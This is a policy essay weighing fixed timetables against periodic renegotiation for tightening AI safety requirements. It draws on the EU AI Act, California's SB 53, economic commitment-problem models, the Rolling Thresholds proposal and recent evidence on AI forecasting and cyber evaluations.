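# Fixed Timetables or Periodic Renegotiation for Tightening AI Safety Requirements

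## How safety requirements for AI are tightened over time

An AI safety requirement is a legal duty on companies that build or sell artificial intelligence, meant to lower the risk that their systems cause serious harm. Some requirements oblige a company to test a model, or to assess its risks and publish the result. Others oblige it to secure its models, especially their weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy. Companies may also have to report dangerous incidents. The most far-reaching requirements give an authority some control over a model's release. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, allows the Commission, the EU's executive, to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Negotiators in the US Senate want a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill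 would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Legislators who expect AI safety requirements to grow stricter can write the dates and levels of later steps into the law at the start, or leave each step to a negotiation nearer the time. Regulated companies will try to influence the result either way, but the two arrangements give them different opportunities to do so.

### The laws and who makes them

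The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted the EU AI Act in 2024 as a single law for all member states. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act's structure as a pyramid. The Act bans a few practices outright and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, only disclosure requirements on a further group, and no requirements on the rest. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk systems.

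A separate chapter of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini. Every developer of such a model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of the most capable models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. Article 55 also requires them to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*).

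In the United States, the states have acted before the federal government. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation,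 but the law does not let the state stop a release.

A committee analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill prescribes no particular standard. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, but the law does not specify how safe the model must be. The law therefore does not yet contain a numerical safety level that a later step could raise.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's thresholds but requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the law firm Wiley (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Congress has produced drafts of AI legislation, but Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues think it is unclear what form federal legislation will now take. They expect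 that states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### Why one level does not last

In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature explains why it expects to legislate on AI safety again. It says that the frontier of AI is moving rapidly and that legislation needs to keep up. It adds that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need further laws.

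Computing thresholds show the problem on a small scale. Legislators use the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for a model's capability because a company can know it in advance and an outsider might be able to check it. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, so a threshold that covers every dangerous model this year may miss some next year. Better hardware also makes computation cheaper, so a threshold that once applied only to the richest companies begins to apply to those with modest budgets. A regulator could therefore have good reasons both to lower and to raise the threshold in the same year, and anyone who fixes a level today is forecasting both trends.

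### Timetables, periodic renegotiation and triggers

A timetable sets in law, in advance, the dates when stated safety requirements begin or become stricter. The EU AI Act has one. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* first lists bans on certain practices from 2 February 2025, followed by duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 and most of the remaining rules from 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems come last, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, because legislators postponed them in 2026.

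These dates stagger the start of different duties but do not make any single duty gradually stricter. California's legislators considered a requirement closer to gradual tightening. One of the successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2030 to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. The legislators removed the audits before passing the bill.

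Under periodic renegotiation, lawmakers or regulators reopen the requirements at set intervals and decide the next level only then. California's SB 53 contains a similar provision. By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and for the first round it accepted comments submitted before 1 June 2026.

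The review is a rather limited form of renegotiation, because the department can only recommend changes and the Legislature does not have to act on them. It also covers only who falls under the law, not what those companies must do. An amended version of SB 1047, the earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, went further. Under the text in LegiScan's *CA SB1047*, a new state agency would have rewritten the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, without a new vote. New York's approach falls between these two. Its new oversight office will include any recommended changes to the law in a report from January 2028, but it can also issue regulations itself, including additional reporting requirements.

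Much depends on the default, meaning what the law requires if legislators take no further action. California's SB 53 stays as it is if the Legislature ignores every report it receives. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a discussion draft that two members of the US House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, put forward in June 2026. The draft would require large developers to undergo independent audits every six months and would freeze state laws on how companies build AI models. Both provisions would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Each law would bring the subject back before legislators on a known date. If legislators then did nothing, companies in California would avoid further duties, while under the House draft they would also be freed from their existing federal duties, though the states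 could legislate again.

A trigger is an event or measurement, such as a model reaching a stated capability, that brings a requirement into force regardless of the date. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk" once it has "high impact capabilities", and its developer then takes on the extra testing and risk duties. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also decide to place a model in this class, taking into account criteria in an annex to the Act.

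The Commission must amend the thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary, so someone still has to decide when a threshold is out of date. The preamble to the Act, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, without a new vote, but it compares a model with its rivals and is not tied to a stated danger.

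Actual laws mix the three arrangements. The EU AI Act sets dates when duties begin, uses a trigger to select the models that bear the heaviest duties, and gives officials discretion to update the trigger. SB 53 sets a computing trigger and requires an annual review of it. In practice, then, lawmakers are usually choosing which arrangement governs the step that companies most want to influence.

### Capture, and what a delay is worth

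An incumbent is a company already established in the regulated market, which in this field mainly means the large AI developers. Capture is the shaping of rules or their enforcement to serve regulated companies instead of the public. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) limits the term to cases where industry influence produced an outcome against the public interest. This excludes bad rules that officials arrived at without industry influence and good rules that a company lobbied for. Regulators also need some of what companies know.

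Incumbents may use capture to get weaker rules, later rules or none. They may instead use it to get strict rules that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot, so that a licence or an audit keeps newcomers out. The economist George Stigler made this second kind famous in 1971, and it is what most commentators on AI mean by "capture".

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to hold back competitors, and two of those doubted that it mattered much. One argued that developers had not yet managed to commercialise their products, which is no longer true. The other thought that regulatory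 barriers matter little when a training run costs a billion dollars. The sample is small and the interviews took place before any of the laws above applied, but they are a good reason not to assume that a company which opposes a rule must be harmed by it, or that one which supports a rule must be hiding something.

In a milder version of the exclusion story, which a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up. SB 53 partly fits this account, since its findings state that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. But legislators may simply have made the best existing practice compulsory, and the $500 million revenue threshold spares most small companies the main burden. The text of the law doesn't show which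 account is right. Because people disagree about what the public interest is (the same study's interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation), it is easier to assess how much influence an arrangement gives incumbents than to prove that capture has occurred.

Much of that influence is directed at timing, because a delay saves companies money even when the rule itself doesn't change. If a requirement costs a company 3 million euros a year to meet, a sixteen-month delay saves it 4 million euros, which it never has to pay later.

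Under the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, companies gain more from a delay than the running costs they save. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, until their design changes significantly. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model by then may keep selling identical units without additional obligations or certification. (Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Each month of delay therefore lets a company bring more products to market under the exemption. If a product's design normally stays the same for three years, one launched the day before the rules apply may never have to meet them.

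Delay also leaves time for the rule itself to change. There may be an election, or a company may persuade legislators to narrow the requirement before it has spent anything on compliance. Legislators probably find it easier to postpone a rule than to repeal it, since they can still support it in principle.

### Influence and conflict

People tend to confuse two questions about timetables and renegotiation, although answering one does not settle the other. The first is which approach leaves incumbents less influence over the requirements that end up binding them. The second is whether a timetable removes the political conflict over a stricter step or only delays it until the step falls due.

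If companies fight each scheduled step as hard as they would have fought a new proposal, the timetable has only changed when the conflict happens. They may still win less often, because they have to persuade a legislature to change the law, whereas under a review like California's they would only have to keep the legislature from acting. A timetable may also run to its end without a fight because incumbents had a great deal of influence when legislators wrote it and secured comfortable levels then.

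Few authors have directly compared fixed timetables with periodic renegotiation for AI. Wei and colleagues, for example, study a related question, the channels through which companies exert influence. The laws are also too new to provide much evidence, since SB 53's first review is due in January 2027 and New York's law is not yet in effect. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from trade agreements and from environmental and health regulation, where governments have used both schedules and periodic reviews for decades. How far that evidence applies to AI is uncertain, because negotiators can set a tariff rate ten years ahead, but nobody can yet specify in comparable terms how safe an AI model of 2030 should be or which test would show it.

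## The case for fixing the timetable in advance

Supporters of fixed timetables argue that a government that decides each step only when it falls due will tend to act too late, even if it is honest and industry has not captured it. The argument comes from economics, and in its original form companies do not lobby.

### The commitment problem

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) concludes that a government that always chooses the best policy for its current situation will usually do worse than one that follows a well-chosen rule. People and companies base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do later. Once they have made those decisions, the government has no reason to consider how the prospect of its policy affected them. This gives it an incentive to abandon an announced policy when it is time to carry it out, which is known as the commitment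 problem.

Their simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, the best policy is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never build the dams. But people can see that it will relent once there are enough houses to protect, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. If people had believed the announcement, they would not have built there, and the government would never have had to refuse them dams. Patents raise the same difficulty. Once someone has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but few people would recommend this, because inventors would stop inventing.

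In the two-period version of the argument, social welfare S depends on people's decisions x₁ and x₂ and on the government's policies π₁ and π₂. Because people look ahead, their first decision x₁ depends on both policies. When the second period arrives x₁ is in the past, so the government chooses π₂ to satisfy

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that chose both policies at the start would add a further term to the left-hand side:

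(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term measures how the later policy affects welfare by changing earlier behaviour. It is zero only if people ignore future policy or if their early decisions make no difference to welfare. For AI, x₁ would be the work a developer does this year on testing and securing its models, and π₂ would be the government's decision in two years on whether to enforce a stricter requirement. Neither condition for a zero term seems likely to hold in this case.

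Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since the government in their model takes the whole future into account. Nor does the result depend on ignorance about what policies do. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it holds even in a society of identical households with no conflicting interests. In explaining Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize in economics (2004), the prize committee treated the problem as affecting many policy decisions, including tax rates and monetary policy. If a government can have reasons to postpone a rule when nobody is lobbying it, a postponed AI requirement does not by itself prove capture.

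The argument supports binding a future government, but not necessarily to a fixed date. Kydland and Prescott allow a policy to depend on observable events, so a law that tightens requirements when a specified event occurs could fit their argument as well as one that sets dates. They also assume that everyone agrees on the objective, but nobody can yet say how safe a future AI model should be.

### Companies that count on more time

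Trade economists found the same problem in policies that protect an industry temporarily. A government shields a domestic firm from imports so that it can modernise, and threatens to open the market later. But if the firm hasn't modernised by then, opening the market may ruin it, and the government would rather extend the protection. *To Open or Not to Open* (Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero Luchtenberg, 2007) quotes the economist Aaron Tornell on the firm's incentives. A firm that invests too little gets its protection renewed and saves the cost of the investment, and it gives up only the savings that new technology would have brought.

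Matsuyama (1990), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Trade Liberalization Game*, analysed this as a game of timing with no final round, in which the government uses the threat of liberalisation to make the firm invest. One equilibrium of the game produces the ideal period of temporary protection, and neither side could gain at any point by departing from it alone. But this equilibrium fails the stricter test of being "renegotiation-proof". If the firm has not invested when the time comes to punish it, the government and the firm would both prefer to forget the past and start again. A firm that expects to renegotiate has little reason to invest.

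*Innovation under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* (Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné, 1995) applies the problem to regulation. A government that waits for the industry to be ready encourages it to delay, but one that sets a date regardless of readiness will want to revise it if the industry is unprepared. The paper mentions Klaus Töpfer, a German environment minister who threatened to make carmakers take back the 2 million cars scrapped in Germany each year. Volkswagen and others hurried to set up disassembly systems. Töpfer had set 1993 as the deadline before tougher rules, but he did not keep to it.

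In their model, the more a government values having a successful technology of its own, the less effort the domestic firm makes to develop one. They describe governments that care "too much too openly about domestic competitiveness" as taken hostage. This is worrying for AI policy because, as Abiri (2025) describes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, officials in several countries have come to treat safety rules as a handicap in a race for technological leadership. A developer that hears this from the officials who will enforce a future deadline can reasonably doubt that they will enforce it.

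As a remedy, Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné propose imposing the strict standard at random rather than on a timetable. In each period, the government imposes it with a probability just high enough to keep the firm working, and that probability falls as the firm completes stages of the new technology. Tax authorities do something similar when they choose whom to audit. A legislature would probably not decide at random whether a law takes effect, but companies that can't predict its vote may be in much the same position.

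Other economists think the problem is easier to solve. Miravete, in *Time-Consistent Protection with Learning by Doing*, finds that the fall in firms' costs as they gain experience can be enough to overcome the government's inability to commit. In Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero Luchtenberg's model, temporary protection can succeed if at least one firm is patient enough, though the government must be patient too when the technological gap is large. But they also report a 1995 result by Wright that the inconsistency persists even when everyone can observe the firm's efforts and costs. This matters for laws like California's SB 53, which rely mainly on disclosure, because it implies that publishing how little a company has prepared does not give the government a reason to enforce a rule against it.

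### The government's choice on the day

A small game with invented numbers shows how much difference a timetable has to make. Suppose a law will impose a new safety requirement in two years. Preparing costs a company 10. If the government enforces the rule against a company that isn't ready, the company loses 25. A company would therefore prepare if it put the chance of enforcement above 10/25, or 40 percent.

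Suppose the date arrives and no company is ready. Enforcement would bring a safety benefit of 20 but cause disruption of 30, because customers would lose services they rely on. Enforcing the rule would leave the government 10 worse off, so it postpones. The companies foresee this and don't spend money preparing. Yet if they had all prepared, the country could have had the same safety benefit with no disruption, at a cost of 10 per company.

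The result changes if postponing does the government political damage, for example because ministers have to pass an amendment in public and explain why they are letting companies off. If the damage is greater than 10, they will enforce the rule even against an industry that has done nothing to prepare. Companies that understand this will prepare, so the disruption will not occur and the government will never suffer the damage. If the damage is only 8, the government still postpones, the companies still don't prepare, and the government is 8 worse off than if it had never announced a date.

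Supporters of timetables are in effect making a claim about this number. A legislature visibly breaks a promise if it stops a scheduled step, but not if it ignores a Californian review. How much it loses by breaking that promise is an empirical question that cannot be answered from the game.

Companies can also influence the other numbers. They know best how disruptive enforcement would be, and they make it more disruptive by staying unready. If the expected disruption rises from 30 to 60, the political penalty needed to hold the date rises from 10 to 40. But if a serious accident persuades the government that the safety benefit is 35 instead of 20, and the expected disruption is still 30, the government will enforce the rule without any political penalty.

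The game also assumes that spending 10 guarantees readiness. A car company facing an emissions limit may have a fair idea of what compliance will require. But an AI developer required to show in 2029 that a model cannot be misused in some way might spend ten times as much and still fail, because nobody yet knows how to show that. In that case, setting a date that the government cannot back out of only guarantees the disruption.

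### When one company is ready

With more than one company, the government's position can improve without any political penalty. Suppose there are two companies and only one has prepared. Customers of the unprepared company can switch to the other, so enforcing the rule against the unprepared company brings a benefit of 10 and disruption of only 5. The government therefore enforces it, and the prepared company wins some new business. The table shows what each company gains or loses.

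| | Company B prepares | Company B does not prepare |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A prepares** | A: −10, B: −10. The rule applies. | A: −10 plus new business, B: −25. The rule applies. |
| **Company A does not prepare** | A: −25, B: −10 plus new business. The rule applies. | A: 0, B: 0. The government postpones. |

If the new business is worth more than 10, each company does better by preparing, no matter what the other does, so both prepare. Both would be better off if neither prepared, since a postponement costs them nothing, but neither can trust the other to stay unready. Competition makes them prepare, as the political cost did in the one-company case. The usual examples of firms that were ready first are Honda, with American car emission limits, and DuPont, with the phase-out of ozone-depleting gases.

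If the new business is worth less than 10, there are two equilibria, one in which both companies prepare and one in which neither does. A company that expects its rival to prepare will prepare too, because otherwise it faces enforcement alone and loses 25. If the new business is worth 4, for example, a company should prepare if it thinks there is more than a 2 in 7 chance that its rival will. Both companies prefer the outcome in which neither prepares, and they will presumably choose it if they can reach an understanding, for instance through a trade association.

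It isn't obvious which case describes AI. Business customers can often switch easily between developers' models, which suggests large gains for a company that is ready when its rivals aren't. But the company benefits only if it has the computing capacity to serve its rivals' customers. And if every developer fails to meet a requirement for the same technical reason, customers will have no ready company to switch to.

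Several economists have found two equilibria of this kind in more careful models. Karp (2008), in *Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies*, found multiple investment equilibria when firms anticipate "command and control" rules, meaning direct limits on what each firm may do. In the model in Biais and Landier (2025), *Emission caps and investment in green technologies*, firms invest first and the government then decides whether to cap emissions. Each firm's investment makes clean technology cheaper for the others. If firms expect a cap, they invest heavily, which makes the cap affordable, and the government imposes it. If they expect no cap, they invest little, clean technology stays expensive, and the government doesn't impose one. For some parameter values both outcomes are possible, and firms' expectations determine which one occurs.

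A published date may therefore also persuade each company that the others will prepare, even if it does not change the government's own incentives. This is a weaker kind of commitment because it lasts only as long as people believe in it.

Biais and Landier also note that their result reverses if the damage from emissions rises steeply as emissions accumulate. A lack of investment then makes the government more willing to act. They think this is the less plausible case for the climate. It could be more plausible for AI if unprepared companies are also releasing more dangerous models each year, though nobody has calibrated such an economic model for AI.

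Some of their evidence that companies invest according to the policy they expect comes from research by Ramadorai and Zeni. Between 2011 and 2015, companies expected steadily less climate regulation, and their emissions rose. In 2016, the year after governments announced the Paris climate agreement, companies expected more regulation and then sharply increased their efforts to cut emissions. The price of European emission permits is also suggestive. Companies can store permits for later, so the price reflects both current limits and the ones they expect. It stayed below 10 euros until 2018, reached 100 euros in 2023 after the EU had tightened the system, and stood at about 67 euros in April 2025.

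These are good reasons to believe that expectations matter, but they give less support to the idea that a date in a law is enough to create the right ones. Biais and Landier describe a case where a date was not enough. The EU announced that it would ban new combustion-engine cars from 2035, but only a few manufacturers invested seriously. The ban began to look very costly, and the EU started to weaken it.

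Another option is to change the form of the rule. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (1998) examines firms that refuse to invest so that the regulator has to drop a proposed regulation. An emissions tax may not defeat this tactic, but tradeable permits can. With permits, there is an equilibrium in which every firm invests and the government goes ahead with the regulation, even if no permits are traded. AI safety requirements have no obvious unit that companies could trade, except perhaps computing power.

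### Distant costs, planning and a public test

Supporters of timetables also have arguments that do not depend on game theory. One is that companies resist a distant cost less than a near one. A company that discounts the future at 15 percent a year treats a cost of 10 million euros due in five years like one of about 5 million today. Its executives may also expect to have left by then. Legislators might therefore be able to pass a strict requirement for 2031 that they could not pass for next year.

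This is plausible, but the discount disappears as the date approaches. In the fifth year the company faces the full 10 million and has twice as much reason to fight as it had at the start. It is also unclear why a company quietly accepts a distant requirement. It may care little about the distant future, or it may not believe the requirement will ever apply. Whether companies spend more on one large contest or on many small ones is a separate question.

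Modest first steps may weaken opposition to later ones. *A Theory of Gradual Trade Liberalization* describes how this can happen with tariffs. After a first round of cuts, some resources leave the protected industry and lose the skills that were useful only there. Those resources are then less of an obstacle to cooperation, and a further round becomes possible. Similarly, an AI developer that has hired a testing team to meet a mild requirement might have less to lose from a stricter one. However, it might also have a larger and more experienced staff to argue against the stricter requirement.

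Companies can also plan around a known date. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that companies report smoother development under well-designed governance, whereas unclear liability paralyses them. However, Abiri argues against deregulation in general, and much of the research cited on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. The argument for a known date seems right for investments that take years, such as secure data centres. It is weaker for a developer that replaces its main model every few months and cannot predict what its products will be able to do by that date.

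A predictable schedule also does little for companies that cannot act on it. Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero Luchtenberg describe Mexican textile firms under an industry-wide labour contract that limited a weaver to 6 looms, when one weaver could tend 20 automatic ones. The contract's main terms dated from 1912, and the industry did not abolish it until 1994. The researchers consider Mexico's tariff cuts after it signed the North American Free Trade Agreement completely predictable, but the companies still failed to adjust as the tariff on cotton cloth fell from about 15 percent in 1993 to zero in 1999.

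Finally, a fixed date lets journalists, opposition parties and campaigners check whether a requirement took effect on time, even if they understand little about the requirement itself. When EU legislators postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in 2026, the delay was obvious. If officials at a periodic review choose a weaker requirement than they might have, outsiders have no earlier promise to compare it with. The visibility of a missed date is one source of the political cost in the game above. Changes to content are harder to see, because legislators can keep the date and quietly narrow what falls due on it.

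### The Rolling Thresholds proposal

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, an online proposal, is the most detailed attempt to apply a fixed calendar to the most advanced AI. It would put every leading developer on the same annual schedule, to slow the development of superintelligence without stopping it.

The regulator sets a ceiling on the size of a training run, measured for example in computing operations, and raises it every 1 January. Companies must register their plans beforehand, including how they expect the model to behave and when they would halt training. The regulator treats all models submitted by 30 June as if they had arrived together, and spends the next six months testing them. It approves those that behave as expected and show no signs of deception or unsafe behaviour, and companies may sell them from 31 December. Safety researchers then have a year to study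 the approved models and design tests for the next generation. If no model of the new size passes, the regulator postpones the next rise until one does. Regulation ends automatically for models two or three generations old, and anyone may then train them without oversight.

The common window is meant to remove the reward for rushing, since a company that cuts corners and finishes in a month still has to wait until December. The promise of deregulation protects companies from a hostile regulator, which can at worst delay a model by a few years. The author also hopes that a pace set in advance, with a precedent of approvals, will make temporary pauses less likely to become permanent. This is also a commitment problem, but here the companies need to be able to rely on the government's promise, as inventors do with patents.

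The calendar schedules permission to build larger models rather than stricter duties, which changes the companies' incentives. In the preparation game, an industry that is collectively unready gets a postponement of duties it dislikes, whereas under Rolling Thresholds, an industry whose models all fail loses the larger training runs it wants. Companies would therefore have little reason to fight the date but strong reason to fight over the tests, because the regulator decides what counts as a pass and therefore whether the ceiling rises. The author proposes limits on what the regulator may evaluate, a technically competent board, and rules that make staff sell relevant investments and wait before taking industry jobs. These are sensible precautions against regulatory capture, but the pass mark would still be open to dispute every year.

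Most of the objections concern progress that a ceiling on computation doesn't limit. The author concedes that the plan does not directly regulate better algorithms, and doubts that a regulator could recognise an important one, though it can measure computation. One commenter worries that a sudden algorithmic advance would let a developer do existing tasks with 10 to 100 times fewer resources. The developer might then use the model internally and never submit it for approval. The plan relies on access to the market to make companies comply, so it has little power over a model that nobody is trying to sell.

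Automatic deregulation makes the difficulty worse. Suppose, for illustration, that each year the ceiling triples and better algorithms make each operation three times as productive. A training run at the limit from two years ago uses a ninth of the computation now allowed, but two years of better algorithms make it nine times as effective as it would have been then. That is enough to match last year's most capable model. Anyone could train such a model without oversight, only one year behind the regulated frontier. If algorithms improve faster than the ceiling rises, the unregulated model overtakes last year's best.

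Developers can also make a model more capable after training, for example by letting it use more computation to reason before it answers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this shift threatens any regime that regulates models by the scale of their initial training. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* lists the problem and asks whether the way a company runs a model should also need approval. Other commenters point to the theft or leakage of algorithms, and doubt that current governments could enforce anything this complicated.

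Another commenter objects that the regulator might never let the ceiling rise. Every model will be at least somewhat dangerous as models approach superintelligence, the commenter argues, so a cautious regulator will keep refusing approval and the annual schedule will become an indefinite pause. Some people would welcome that, but it isn't the bargain the plan offers companies. The author insists that the regulator must keep to its schedule, but doesn't settle how fast the ceiling should rise or whether the regulator may adjust it with notice. If adjustments are allowed, companies and their critics can both press for them before each January.

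## The case for periodic renegotiation

Supporters of periodic renegotiation would wait for better evidence before deciding how fast a ceiling like the one in Rolling Thresholds should rise, because nobody yet knows how dangerous the models of 2029 will be, or in what way. They accept that this gives companies another chance to influence each step.

### Requirements aimed at the wrong risk

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, makes one version of this argument in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company believed AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or might behave dangerously without anyone directing it. But it did not know exactly what form these risks would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. A law written then could easily have imposed pointless work while missing the most serious dangers.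 Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws such as California's SB 53, hoping that the evidence from them would help legislators write more precise rules later.

Amodei's own evidence comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules about the safeguards that more capable models need. He says that when the company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, it repeatedly finds that items that matter very little can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Anthropic can rewrite its policy when this happens, but a legislature would find it much harder to rewrite a law.

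He doesn't explain how he arrived at 95 percent, and Anthropic both wrote the lists and judged which items mattered. A regulated company also has an interest in describing safety duties as wasteful. Still, Anthropic knew its models better than any legislator did and had good reasons to write a useful list. If it chose badly anyway, as this account says, it is hard to see why a parliament would do better.

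Mainly detailed rules are at risk of going out of date. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a broad principle, such as requiring advanced AI systems to be safe and secure, with a specific rule that developers must test their models under a named protocol. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. The chapter recommends starting mostly with principles, while regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers comply and governments urgently build their own expertise. The rules could then become more specific over time.

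A legislature could base a timetable on a principle that is unlikely to go out of date. For example, it might require developers to keep the risk of mass casualties acceptably low from 2029. But in 2029 somebody would have to decide what "acceptably low" meant, and companies would press their views on that person, so the level would still be negotiated even though the date was fixed.

Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their advice and accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong. They assume, for instance, that safety practices are still immature and that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. The last two assumptions make flexibility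 both more necessary and riskier, because a company can more easily mislead a regulator that depends on it for information.

### How far AI moved in 2025 and 2026

How quickly a requirement goes out of date depends partly on how well people can forecast AI progress. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

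| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, measured in human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
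| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Some forecasts were fairly accurate, and others were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median predictions for 2025 were mostly close. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, on which forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that the measurable parts were happening at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly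 expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. But the largest error Epoch AI found was in cybersecurity, one of the areas that safety requirements are supposed to cover.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had similar trouble with its own cyber forecasts. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then surpassed the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A legislator planning two years ahead would have expected an eightfold increase in task length based on the first estimate and a 34-fold increase based on the second.

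In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack that would take people about 20 hours and that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was a fairly easy target, with no active defenders. AISI warned that tests without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models, and spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy.

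AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The network had stronger security controls than the one in April, and AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168.

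Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons not to treat this result as proof that the models could break into any real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no person or AI system responded to the intrusion, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These are important limits on what the result shows about real attacks, but they are a weaker excuse for the forecast, since AISI designed the test and presumably knew about everything except the router mistake when it made its prediction.

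Suppose a legislature had decided in April 2026 that from 2028 every developer must run The Last Ones and report the result. By December 2026, before the requirement took effect, the test would already have been so easy that it no longer distinguished the leading models. Engadget reports that after the December result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A legislature that had set its 2028 cyber requirements in 2025 would have relied on such an analysis.

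This evidence supports frequent revision, but it gives companies little reason to ask for weaker rules. Most of the errors were underestimates, so an honest review would more often have found a requirement too lax than too strict. An annual review could have been too slow, because the two AISI results came less than eight months apart.

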